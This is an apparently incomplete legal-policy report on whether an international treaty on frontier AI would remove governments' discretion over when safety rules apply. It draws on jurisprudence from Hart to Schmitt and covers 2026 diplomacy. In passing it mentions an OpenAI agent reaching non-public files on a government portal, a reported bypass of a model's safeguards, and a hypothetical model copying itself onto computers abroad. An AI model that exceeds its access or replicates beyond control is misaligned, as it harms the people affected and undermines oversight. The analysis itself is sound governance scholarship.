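# Whether Binding International Law on Frontier AI Removes Political Discretion over When Safety Rules Apply

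## What it means for a treaty to remove discretion, and what binds frontier AI today

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies build them, mostly in the United States and China, and any binding law on their work is largely national or regional. Since 2023, politicians, lawyers and researchers have called for international law that would bind the states where these companies operate. Baker (2024) reported in *International law and advanced AI* that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had raised the possibility of such law for systems above a certain level of capability, and that Pope Francis and The Elders, a group of former politicians, had called for a treaty. In September 2026, the lawyers Koh and Walton (2026) argued in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* that technology executives' warnings required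 urgent international legal efforts.

A treaty is appealing partly because people hope it would take safety out of day-to-day politics. A safety rule would apply whenever its conditions were met, whether or not a president or party leader found it convenient. Lawyers and political theorists disagree about whether law can do this.

Suppose a group of states ratifies a treaty whose only operative rule is that no party shall allow a dangerous training run on its territory. A training run is the long computation, often weeks or months on thousands of chips, that turns data into a working model. A company in one of these states begins a run. A rival state protests that the run is dangerous, the host government replies that it is routine, and the company's own engineers disagree among themselves. Everyone accepts that the treaty is in force, but the prohibition has no effect on this run until somebody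 with the authority to do so declares the run dangerous. That could be the host government, the rival state, an inspectorate, a court or a majority of the parties. They would all be judging the same computation, but each has something different to gain from the answer.

The drafters might try to remove discretion by replacing "dangerous" with a quantity of computation. Measurement could then largely determine whether the rule applies. But someone would still have to choose the quantity, and Baker expected that states would have to revise any such threshold as the technology advanced.

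### Trigger, binding law, discretion

A trigger is the condition that makes a safety rule or a penalty apply. In the example, it is the word "dangerous". A law is binding when it creates a legal obligation, whether or not anyone can enforce it. For instance, a treaty between two nuclear powers can bind both, although no police force could compel either. Discretion is freedom to choose between outcomes that the rule does not settle. A government that trains a forbidden model despite a clear rule is therefore breaking the law, not using discretion, and a better-drafted trigger will not solve that problem.

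Political discretion matters most here. Whoever exercises it holds public power and is free to weigh factors unrelated to the safety of a training run, such as a pending trade deal or a lead over a rival.

### Rules, standards and the disputed margin

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour is a rule, while "drive safely" is a standard. A police officer can enforce the speed limit by reading a radar gun. To judge whether someone drove safely, she has to weigh the rain, the traffic and the state of the tyres, and a court may later weigh them differently. Louis Kaplow, an American law professor, argued in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that the difference is essentially one of timing, because lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while officials and judges give a standard its content afterwards. A rule takes more work to write and less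 to apply, so on his analysis it is the better choice when the same conduct comes up often.

Kaplow's reasoning favours a standard over a hard number in an AI treaty, because frontier training runs are few and differ from one another, whereas motorists pass speed cameras by the million. But two rival governments that distrust each other may well prefer a crude number to a well-chosen word, and accept that it fits badly, because neither can bend the number in its own favour. The fit can be very bad. A speed limit catches the careful driver who exceeds it on an empty motorway and misses the drunk driver who stays just under it.

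Even a rule leaves officials some discretion in borderline cases. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the example of a by-law that forbids vehicles in a park. A family car is plainly a vehicle, but roller skates, a bicycle or a child's electric toy car may or may not be. Hart held that general words have a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases in which the official has to choose. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he gave two reasons why drafters cannot eliminate the penumbra. They cannot foresee every combination of facts, and they have not decided what they want in cases they have not imagined. The drafters of the park by-law, for example, had not decided whether quiet for older visitors mattered more than letting children drive toy cars. Both reasons apply especially strongly to frontier AI, because it surprises even its developers.

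Lon Fuller, who answered Hart in 1958, thought that nobody applies even the core of a rule without some thought about its purpose. He imagined local patriots who wanted to set up a working military truck in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, yet most people would hesitate to say that the by-law forbids the memorial. An AI treaty would face the same problem with, say, an enormous training run that produces only a weather model. Hart's defenders can reply that the by-law does forbid the memorial and that the council should grant an exception. That reply preserves the rule, but it requires someone with the power to grant exceptions.

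An official can have the final say on what the law is and still get it wrong. Hart compared two games. In the first, there is a scoring rule, and the scorer's ruling is final even when it is wrong. In the second, which he called "scorer's discretion", the only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer thinks fit. Players cannot appeal in either game, but in the first the scorer can make a mistake, other people can recognize it, and players can predict most of the results without him.

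Ronald Dworkin, Hart's best-known critic, distinguished three senses of "discretion" in *The Model of Rules* (1967). He compared discretion to the hole in a doughnut, because it exists only as a space left open by the restrictions around it. A sergeant whose lieutenant orders him to take his five most experienced men on patrol has discretion in a weak sense, because he needs judgement to apply the standard the order sets. An umpire has discretion in another weak sense when nobody above him may overturn his call. If the lieutenant tells the sergeant to take any five men he likes, the sergeant has discretion in the strong sense, because the order gives him no standard for choosing them. People can still blame him for choosing stupidly, but they cannot say that his choice disobeyed the order.

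A clause that lets a council act "if a training run presents a serious risk of loss of human control" gives the council weak discretion. Whether the risk is serious may be hard to judge, but some answers are better than others, and trade interests are irrelevant to the question. A clause that lets the council act "as it sees fit" gives it strong discretion. Drafters can remove strong discretion fairly easily by writing in a standard. Removing the need for judgement takes a rule, with the limits that Hart and Fuller described. The umpire's discretion, which is the authority to make the final decision, is the hardest to remove because every chain of appeal ends with somebody.

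### Removal, constraint, relocation

Three claims about binding law on frontier AI now come apart, and people who argue about treaties often slide from one to another.

The removal claim, that nobody is left to choose, is true of a given decision only if the text and the facts together yield a single lawful answer and the consequence follows without anyone making a further decision. A practical test is to give the same file to two honest officials with opposed national interests. If both must reach the same result, and neither they nor their superiors may lawfully set it aside, the treaty has removed discretion at that point. The test allows for the competence needed to do something like read a meter, because a claim that could be refuted on that ground would not be worth testing.

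The constraint claim is weaker. The same people choose as before, but they have fewer options, or some options now have worse consequences. Establishing this takes evidence of how governments behave, in addition to the treaty's text. Such evidence would be a government that wanted to go ahead with a training run but held back because of the treaty, or one that went ahead and then lost trade, faced retaliation or had to defend itself in public.

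The relocation claim is that a treaty moves the choice to someone else. Showing this requires naming who decides before the treaty and who decides after it. Before, it might be a president; after, it might be an inspectorate, a voting council or a panel of engineers who set the technical annex. Relocation can be a great improvement, but it can also give a political decision to people who are unelected and get less public scrutiny.

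Kaplow's point about timing complicates this sorting, because negotiators who fix a number in advance are still making a choice, only earlier. It is more useful to assess discretion at the time a real case arises. If nobody may change the number then, the treaty has removed discretion over that case, even though negotiators chose the number. If a committee may revise it, the committee now has the discretion.

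### Where judgement can enter

A treaty involves decisions at several points, and it may remove discretion at some of them but not others. This report separates six points, using a working division that is not taken from any treaty or author.

- Defining the danger: someone picks the word or the number that serves as the trigger, and someone revises it.
- Permitting an activity: where the law forbids a run until an authority licenses it, the authority judges whether this applicant has shown enough.
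- Finding a breach: a building draws far more electricity than its owner can explain, and someone decides whether that amounts to a violation.
- Imposing a consequence: after the finding, someone decides whether sanctions follow, which ones, and when they end.
- Granting an exemption or an exit: a state pleads national security or gives notice that it is leaving, or the parties conclude that the danger has passed and lift the restrictions.
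- Using force: a state that believes a forbidden run is under way considers destroying the data centre.

A treaty could leave almost no discretion at one of these points and a great deal at the next. One design that Baker laid out would require a state to notify the others before it trains an advanced system, so that they can meet and discuss precautions. Another would require the state to get approval from the others or from a treaty body. Both texts could use exactly the same trigger, but the host government would keep the decision under the first, though it would have to listen to complaints, while the other states or the treaty body would decide under the second.

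### What exists in December 2026

No binding worldwide treaty specific to frontier AI existed at the start of December 2026. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, called on member states to "begin discussions" on a framework for managing the risks. His request suggests that such a treaty is still a long way off.

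Binding law does exist below that level, including the European Union's AI Act. Tam's *United States* reports that a Californian statute in effect since January 2026 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, that a New York law takes effect in January 2027, and that Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. Tam adds that the federal government has mostly relied on voluntary measures. The Council of Europe's convention on AI is a treaty, but its subject is human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has written the most detailed text for a worldwide halt, but it is a proposal by researchers.

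Governments already decide without a treaty when AI is too dangerous. In June 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, the US government directed the AI company Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, after concern about a reported way round their safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody for 18 days. US officials had decided what was too dangerous and for whom, and their decision affected users in other countries. The episode left unclear what evidence the government had and who could have reviewed it.

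#### The US-China channel

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have their own arrangement, which came out of Chinese leader Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September 2026. *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) quotes a White House fact sheet announcing a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. The two governments also agreed to establish a channel for incidents. "Super intelligence" is President Donald Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the name does not imply a particular level of capability.

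The announcement set no trigger for using the channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. The Tribune's opinion article *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) contrasted this with the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, which it said worked because both governments knew what a nuclear incident looked like. The contrast is sound, although the 1963 memorandum had no precise threshold either; it provided for a direct link "in time of emergency", which is a broad standard. If the article is right, that standard was workable because both sides had a common understanding of the central cases, or in Hart's terms because it had a large core; the core for AI incidents is still small.

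Specialists interviewed by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, differed on what would trigger use of the channel. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. In September 2026 the Australian prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had reached non-public files on a government health statistics portal. Biometric Update reports that a later review found the agent had accessed no sensitive personal data. If the portal had been Chinese, the incident would have required a call to Beijing under Triolo's trigger, but probably not under Chan's.

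Triolo added that a threshold between the two governments would not be enough. Each would first need a domestic system that requires its own companies to report serious incidents, because a government can only pass on incidents it knows about. Officials and company staff would therefore have to use judgement at least twice before one government notified the other, first in a company and then in a ministry.

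#### What the November meeting added

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. Before the meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him telling CNBC afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He also said in the interview that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

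The first of these commitments covers every military decision in which AI plays a part, while the second covers only the launch of major operations, and someone must decide which operations are major. It is also unclear what "involved" requires, since a commander who has ten seconds to approve a machine's list of targets is involved in some sense. VOA reported that the understanding appeared in no written statement after the talks, so no text exists that might settle these points. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer communication on safety risks and for AI that "always remains under human control", but it does not mention military operations, the incident channel or a threshold.

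An unwritten understanding can still bind a state. In 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice held Norway to an oral assurance about Greenland that its foreign minister had given a Danish diplomat. But such a promise binds only if the state meant to bind itself, and little in Bessent's or Xinhua's wording suggests that. Trump's remarks are mixed. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), in The Epoch Times, reports that he announced "joint guardrails" and said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not at the cost of trillions of dollars of value. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* also quotes him as saying that both want regulation. But VOA reports that he has also said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". For now, both leaders remain free to decide when safety rules apply.

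#### The call for an institution

Other governments have asked for more. On 21 September 2026, Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, launched a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed it at the launch. The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Kazakhstan, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States and China, whose companies lead the field, did not sign, and neither did Britain or France (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). India, Japan and South Korea were also absent, according to The Tribune.

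The signatories want companies to adopt safety protocols with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. Their third request comes closest to treaty law. They ask UN member states to look into founding a body that could write standards, make verification possible and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The statement creates no obligation and names no threshold. Under the proposal, crossing a threshold would lead to a meeting of states. Even if the threshold were too exact to dispute, those states would still have to decide what to do, with as much discretion as the eventual treaty left them.

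Two later initiatives have not changed the legal position. In November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed President Emmanuel Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety and promised shutdown mechanisms, but Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that CeSIA, a French safety group, objected that the text lacks teeth. Macron told the Barbados summit that 18 heads of state and government had also signed, and argued that access to markets should depend on agreeing to the call's principles. If governments adopted that idea, those who refused would lose market access without a treaty, but each government would decide this for its own market.

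The UN General Assembly has scheduled an informal plenary on responsible AI for 15 December 2026, to build support for a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027. The UN's work on autonomous weapons suggests that any AI treaty may be slow to arrive. The UN took up those weapons in 2013, and in late 2026 Goldberg introduced a discussion in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* with the latest setback to a binding agreement on them. Baker found that the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency came more than ten years after the UN first discussed nuclear supervision, and doubted that states would have as long for AI.

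## The constitutionalist case that law can bind those who decide

Constitutionalists believe that international law can bind powerful states much as a constitution binds a government. Leading constitutionalists accept that somebody has to interpret and apply a treaty, and they argue about who that should be, which reasons should count and who may correct a mistake. Much of their reasoning goes back to a dispute between two jurists in the last years of Germany's Weimar Republic, the democracy Hitler destroyed in 1933.

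### An independent court as guardian

Hans Kelsen helped write Austria's constitution of 1920 and sat on its constitutional court, which could strike down statutes. Germany had no court with that power. In 1929, Kelsen made the case for such a court in *The nature and development of constitutional adjudication*. The German jurist Carl Schmitt answered that guarding the constitution was a political task and belonged to the president. Kelsen replied in 1931, and Vinx, in *The Guardian of the Constitution*, ranks the reply among the sharpest criticisms of Schmitt's constitutional theory.

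Kelsen described a legal system as a hierarchy in which a constitution authorises statutes, statutes authorise decrees, and decrees authorise decisions about particular people. At each level, officials apply a higher rule and create a lower one. A parliament that passes a tax law applies the constitution's provisions on how to legislate but has a wide choice of content, while a tax inspector who assesses one household applies the statute and has very little choice. Kelsen saw this as only a difference of degree. Nobody objects to a court checking the inspector, so he saw no reason in principle why a court should not check the parliament or the president.

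Schmitt thought that a court given such questions would become a political body in disguise. Kelsen accepted most of the premise in his 1931 reply. He argued that judges exercise some political power whenever a statute leaves room for interpretation, and that they have always done so in ordinary cases. In his view, a stake in the outcome is what makes a guardian of the constitution unfit. A president or a government is the most likely to overstep the constitution's limits, and would be judging its own case. Kelsen had already noticed this pattern in nineteenth-century monarchies, where lawyers let the king certify that a law was constitutional although he was the person who most needed checking.

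This defence gives up the removal claim. Two honest judges might read the same constitution differently, and Kelsen's court would still have the last word. He was recommending constraint and relocation, and he attached conditions to them:

- The court itself must annul the unlawful act. Expecting a parliament to cancel its own statute because somebody else had found fault with it was, he thought, "politically naïve".
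- Members of parliament and government may not sit on the court, and legal experts should have a say in choosing the judges.
- Hearings should be public, and perhaps even the judges' deliberations.
- Cases must be able to reach the court without the government's permission. Kelsen suggested giving a parliamentary minority the right to bring them, and creating an independent "constitutional advocate" whose duty would be to challenge unlawful acts.
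- The text must be precise. If a constitution told judges to uphold "justice", they could annul whatever they disliked, which Kelsen called "altogether intolerable".

The last condition matters for an AI treaty. A tribunal enforcing "safe and beneficial AI" would have the sort of power that Kelsen feared, but one deciding whether a company had trained a model without a required test would not. Bassok, in *The Schmitelsen Court*, traces this preference to Kelsen's view that judges get their authority from legal expertise, whereas Schmitt's guardian needed the support of the people. Legal expertise gives judges little basis for deciding whether a model is likely to escape human control.

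Opponents also said that a constitutional court would violate the sovereignty of parliament and the separation of powers. *Dispute over the Guardian of the Constitution* (Górnisiewicz, 2021) sets out Kelsen's answers. A constitution binds parliament as a statute binds an official, so a parliament that pleads sovereignty against it is refusing to be bound. The separation of powers exists so that each branch can check the others, and a court that annuls statutes serves this purpose. Governments that resist international courts also plead sovereignty, and Kelsen thought the interests opposed to an international court with power to annul were very similar to those opposed to a domestic constitutional court.

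Events soon cast doubt on the argument. In July 1932 Chancellor Franz von Papen used a presidential emergency decree to depose the elected government of Prussia, the largest German state. Prussia challenged the decree before the Staatsgerichtshof, a special tribunal for conflicts between the federal government and the states. The tribunal ruled in October that the federal government could not permanently depose the Prussian ministers, but let it keep control of their administration. When Hitler took power three months later, that administration passed to the Nazis. Vinx reports that Kelsen blamed the confused ruling on the tribunal's undue deference to the president, who was responsible for carrying out its judgments, and thought a proper constitutional court would have avoided it. Austria had such a court, but its government disabled it by decree in 1933. Independent review can restrain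 a government that wants to stay within the law, but neither case suggests that it can stop one that has decided not to.

### Disputes too important for judges

Hersch Lauterpacht, who had studied under Kelsen in Vienna, applied the argument to relations between states in *The Function of Law in the International Community* (1933). Governments had long reserved the right to refuse arbitration on matters that touched their "honour" or "vital interests", a phrase that *The Function of Litigation in International Society* traces to the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907. Many lawyers had turned this practice into a theory that some disputes were legal and fit for a court, while others were political and by nature unfit.

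Lauterpacht rejected the usual ways of distinguishing political disputes from legal ones. Some lawyers said that political disputes were those for which the law had no rule. He answered that a court can always reach a decision, because it can fall back on general principles or dismiss a claim that has no basis in law. Others pointed to the importance of the dispute, but importance has no bearing on whether a rule covers the facts, and all disputes between states are political to some extent because states are political bodies. Still others meant disputes in which a state wants the law changed. Lauterpacht replied that a court can decide those too, by finding that the existing law is against the claimant. The ruling may not end the quarrel, and the parties may need to negotiate a new rule, but a court could still decide the dispute by applying the law. Disputes stay out of court because a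 government is unwilling to let a court decide them.

The *Alabama* affair supports him. During the American Civil War, British shipbuilders supplied the Confederacy with warships, including the *Alabama*, which attacked Union merchant ships. The United States demanded compensation. In 1865 the British foreign secretary refused to arbitrate, saying that the British government was the sole guardian of its own honour. Six years later Britain signed a treaty agreeing to arbitration, and in 1872 a tribunal in Geneva ordered it to pay 15.5 million dollars, which it did. Britain had become willing to arbitrate even though the nature of the dispute was the same. The two governments had also set out in the treaty the neutrality rules that the arbitrators were to apply, much as Kelsen would have advised.

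A government told to halt a training run would probably say that national survival was at stake. On Lauterpacht's argument, that would explain why it did not want a tribunal to rule, but would not show that a tribunal was unable to. He likewise argued that a state under attack may have to act first, but that if self-defence is a legal right, the state's own opinion of its case cannot be final. *The Theorist as Judge* (1997) examines how these ideas shaped Lauterpacht's later work as a judge of the International Court of Justice. In a 1957 case, he wrote that France had not validly accepted the court's jurisdiction because it had reserved the right to decide for itself which matters were domestic. The majority decided the case without ruling on that point.

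Lauterpacht showed that a court can always give an answer, but not that the answer will be good. Arbitrators could establish what British officials had known about a ship in Liverpool, but a tribunal asked whether an unfinished model will be dangerous would have to choose between engineers' forecasts. Lauterpacht's reasoning includes no method for making that choice.

### The UN Charter and the idea of a world constitution

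Most constitutionalists have something more modest in mind than a world government. *The Is and the Ought of International Constitutionalism* counts Alfred Verdross, another Viennese jurist from Kelsen's circle, among the early members of the school. The school's best-known recent claim is that the world already has a constitution. In *The United Nations Charter as Constitution of the International Community*, Fassbender (1998) argued that the Charter began as a treaty but that fifty years of practice had strengthened its constitutional character, so that it now applied to every subject of international law. He said this status affects how lawyers should interpret, amend and reform it.

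The UN Charter has features that ordinary treaties lack. Members must carry out the Security Council's decisions, and their obligations under the Charter prevail over those under any other treaty. An amendment binds all members once two-thirds of them, including the five permanent members of the Council, have ratified it, so a state can be bound by a change it voted against. In 2004 the Council required every state to pass laws against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to terrorists. It could in principle do something similar for frontier AI without waiting for a treaty, if no permanent member vetoed it.

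Thomas Kleinlein, a German international lawyer, warns that myths surround this debate and that constitutional language has a "mythological function". The warning is fair, because calling the Charter a constitution gives no court the power to annul a Council decision. By Kelsen's test, a constitution is little more than a "non-binding wish" if acts that violate it cannot be annulled.

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas asked why a powerful state should accept such limits when it believes it can do better alone. He was writing after the United States had invaded Iraq in 2003 without the Security Council's authorisation. In *Does the Constitutionalization of International Law still have a chance?*, Habermas (2006) granted for the sake of argument that American action might achieve the UN's goals more effectively than the UN had, but he still thought it wrong. He argued that a superpower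 that decides alone when to enforce common principles, however sincere, cannot be sure it has separated them from its own interests, because it never has to convince those who disagree. Only a procedure in which the others take part can test its judgement. Habermas proposed a world organisation, rather than a world state, that would deal with peace and basic human rights and depend on its members for armed force.

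His argument fits frontier AI closely. The government best placed to judge a training run is usually the one whose companies are running it, and it may sincerely believe that its own laboratories are the careful ones. But he tends to understate a drawback of the procedure, which is that everyone bears the consequences if the superpower is right and the others are slow or mistaken.

Peters, in *Compensatory Constitutionalism* (2006), gave a more practical reason. Globalisation has moved many decisions beyond the control of national constitutions, and she argued that international law should make up for some of that loss. The US order that led Anthropic to switch off two models is an example, since other countries' constitutions gave users there no vote on it and no court in which to challenge it. Competition between countries can also weaken control. Völkerrechtsblog, a site for international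 lawyers, warns that differing national AI rules encourage developers to move to the jurisdiction with the weakest rules.

### How the mechanism would work on a training run

These authors share a mechanism, which can be followed through the case of the rival states that disagree about whether a run is dangerous.

A treaty gives a tribunal fixed competence, which is the power to decide a defined class of cases, before any dispute arises. The government hosting a training run agrees to this without knowing whether it will be the accuser or the accused, and it can no longer choose the forum once a case turns out badly. When a rival state complains, the host must defend the run in public with reasons that the treaty recognises. It can argue that the computation stayed below the limit, but not that it is ahead and wants to stay ahead. Staying ahead may still be its motive, but it has to produce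 evidence of compliance that others can check. Judges who gain nothing from the run then decide the case. The same finding must have the same consequence whether the host is the United States, China or a small state renting a data centre.

Fixing in law who decides, and making those decisions subject to review, moves the decision to someone else. Public reasons and equal application constrain everyone involved, including the judges, who must explain why two similar training runs were treated differently. Someone still has to exercise judgement about the run itself. The benefits also depend on one another, because even excellent judges achieve little if the strongest party can keep its cases away from them.

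### Who proposes this for AI

Rufo Guerreschi, a campaigner for an international AI body, comes closest to a full constitutionalist design. His *Submittal to Future of Life Institute's "Call for proposed designs for global institutions governing AI"* asks for a constituent assembly, like those that write national constitutions, to create a federal organisation. The organisation would build the most capable safe systems in a jointly run laboratory and "reliably ban unsafe ones". It would take only powers that cannot safely be left to states. A reliable ban would have to bind the United States and China.

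In *As States Charge Towards Superintelligence, we Urgently Need a "Baruch Plan for AI"*, Guerreschi takes as his model the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. He attributes its failure to the need to satisfy all five veto-holding powers, and expects a constituent assembly to avoid this problem. But an assembly can only write the text, and the states with the data centres would still have to join. Bernard Baruch himself had insisted that no veto should protect a state that broke the agreement, a term the Soviet Union rejected, among others.

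Other proposals contain parts of the mechanism. Opinio Juris' *Enforcing an AI Moratorium* (2025) urges the designers of an AI treaty to study the International Criminal Court, though it doesn't present the court as best practice. The court's statute gives heads of state no immunity, and its prosecutor can open an investigation without a government's request if the judges approve, a power similar to that of Kelsen's constitutional advocate. *Regulating AI Across Borders* (Ullah and Sohail, 2025) calls for a binding and enforceable treaty with tiered obligations and a Global AI Observatory. An observatory can supply evidence, but the treaty would be binding in Kelsen's sense only if some body could act on that evidence. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposes the same limit on computing power for all parties, although one of its models, the nuclear non-proliferation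 treaty, lets five states keep weapons that it forbids to the rest.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed halt, relies on a coalition led by the United States and China, and on verification because the two countries distrust each other. A constitutionalist would ask who could rule against them.

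### Consent and the veto

International courts generally have jurisdiction only over states that have accepted it. The United States and China do not currently accept the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, and the United Kingdom is the only permanent member of the Security Council that does. Constitutionalists have two answers to this problem.

One answer is that consent can come early. A state that accepts a court's jurisdiction when it ratifies a treaty has consented to rulings that it will later dislike, as Britain did over the *Alabama*. This answer is sound but limited, and it gives negotiators a reason to put the tribunal into the original AI treaty, because a government already accused of a breach is unlikely to accept one. The other answer, from *Foreign Relations Law and Global Constitutionalism*, is that the consent of states alone is "normatively insufficient",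 because a state's approval matters only as far as it carries the approval of its people. This weakens a government's moral grounds for refusing a court's jurisdiction, but it does not bring the government before the court.

The veto is the harder problem because it lets a permanent member block sanctions against itself and any amendment that would remove this power. If a permanent member loses a case at the International Court and ignores the judgment, the winner's remedy is to ask the Security Council to act, where the loser can veto the request. The Charter only partly applies the principle that nobody should judge their own cause. A party to a dispute must abstain from Council votes on settling it peacefully, but it may vote on coercive measures.

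Peters (2009) replied to the charge that talk of an "international community" disguises an oligarchy. If the community has a constitution, she argued, it has a principle of democracy, which critics can use to expose and attack the privileges of the Security Council's permanent members. Something like this has happened since 2022, when the UN General Assembly began meeting automatically to debate each veto. The state that cast the veto now faces public pressure to explain itself, though the veto remains as strong as before.

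Courts have also constrained the Security Council indirectly. The Council had listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as a supporter of terrorism, and an EU regulation froze his assets. In 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled that regulation because he had not been able to see or contest the evidence. The Council's own listing stood, but the Council now risked losing European enforcement, and in 2009 it created an ombudsperson to review such listings. Regional or national courts might constrain an AI body in the same way, at least where it needed their countries' help.

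### What would count against the position

*The Appeal of the Project of Global Constitutionalism to Public International Lawyers* distinguishes constitutionalists who think a global constitution already exists from those who recommend one. An unanswered veto is evidence against the first view, but constitutionalists who hold the second can say it shows why reform is necessary. Those constitutionalists need to say which results would change their minds, or they could use the same reply to excuse every failure.

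Biased judges would weaken the constitutionalist case that law can bind those who decide. In *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?* (2005), Eric Posner and Miguel de Figueiredo found strong evidence that judges favour the states that appoint them and states about as wealthy as their own. One biased vote seldom decides a case there because the court has fifteen judges, but it would matter more on a tribunal of five with an American and a Chinese member.

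Evidence that rulings change the conduct of weak states only would also count against the position. The record of the International Criminal Court provides some. The Philippines arrested its former president, Rodrigo Duterte, on the court's warrant in 2025, but Mongolia, a member of the court, did not arrest Vladimir Putin when he visited in 2024. Powerful states may also disable a court that rules against them. The World Trade Organization had compulsory jurisdiction, and its appeals body ruled against the United States several times. US governments then blocked new appointments until the body lost its quorum in December 2019.

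Speed also matters for AI, because international cases often take years and a training run may take months. The International Court of Justice can, however, order binding interim measures within weeks. If an AI tribunal could not rule before most of the disputed runs had finished, even with honest judges and willing parties, the host governments would in practice still decide when the safety rules apply.

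## The realist case that power decides when the rules apply

Realists expect host governments to decide when the rules apply, even where a tribunal works quickly. They hold that the interests and power of states determine when an international rule applies, regardless of its text. *Law, War, and Four Modes of Conflict* (2019) collects versions of this view from the ancient Greek historian Thucydides and the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz. In Thucydides' account, powerful states act as they please and weaker ones have to put up with it. Clausewitz thought the limits that international law places on force were hardly worth mentioning.

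Critics of treaties often treat three arguments as one: no rule can describe an emergency in advance, states keep agreements only while it suits them, and a good lawyer can argue either side of any case. Someone could accept any one of these and reject the other two, and different evidence bears on each.

### Emergencies that no rule foresees

Carl Schmitt set out the argument about emergencies in *Political Theology* (1922), whose first chapter opens, "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." Schmitt reasoned that a general rule presupposes normal conditions. Its drafters cannot foresee what an extreme emergency will look like or what it will take to end it, so nobody can use the rule to determine whether such an emergency exists. A constitution can at most say who may act. That person decides whether normal life has broken down, what to do about it and when it has returned. Schmitt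 reserved the word "exception" for rare cases in which the state suspends the whole legal order to preserve itself, and he did not count every emergency decree as one.

Article 48 of the Weimar constitution let the president take "necessary measures" when public order was in danger, and suspend seven listed articles on basic rights. Most German lawyers read the list as a limit on the president's emergency powers. George Schwab, who translated Schmitt's *Political Theology*, explains that Schmitt thought the list limited only which rights the president could suspend and left him free to take other measures. So somebody had to interpret even a list that was supposed to limit the president's discretion.

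Parliament could demand an end to the president's measures. Schmitt granted that such checks, like time limits, make the question of sovereignty less important, but denied that they eliminate it. In July 1930 parliament voted to cancel a set of emergency decrees. President Hindenburg dissolved it the same day and reissued the decrees in revised form within two weeks. The check failed because the president could dissolve parliament, a power that a better constitution could have withheld during an emergency. Drafters who cannot foresee an emergency can still specify who declares it, require reasons, set an expiry date for the powers and protect whoever may end them sooner. Schmitt's argument shows that someone has to judge whether an emergency exists, but leaves open how tightly the law can constrain that person. Schmitt joined the Nazi Party in 1933 and defended a government that recognised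 no such limits.

An AI treaty could easily face an emergency that its drafters had not imagined. Suppose that a model trained legally, far below the treaty's limit, starts copying itself onto computers in several countries. A treaty that regulates only training runs would not cover this, and somebody would act anyway. Schmitt held that the sovereign is whoever decides on the exception, but he was writing about a single state with one president and one army. Applied to a treaty, his formula would let each government decide for itself that the conditions for keeping its promises had ended. A withdrawal clause that a state may invoke on its own judgement comes close to granting that power explicitly.

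Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, two American law professors, revived the argument after the attacks of September 2001. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), they argued that judges and legislators should defer to the executive in an emergency because they lack its information and speed. Their later book *The Executive Unbound* argued that law does little to restrain modern American presidents, and that elections and the need for public trust restrain them more. The order that led Anthropic to switch off two models in June 2026 fits this account fairly well, since officials acted fast on evidence that outsiders could not assess.

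American history also includes a clear counterexample. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike that he said would endanger the troops. The Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. Truman returned the mills, and the strike went ahead. But presidents often do not need to defy the law. In a 2005 foreword to Schmitt's book, Strong repeats the political theorist William Scheuerman's observation that American statutes already contained enough emergency powers, with no end date, to give the executive a free hand. Congress had granted that discretion and could narrow it, though it might need to override a veto.

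### Compliance as self-interest

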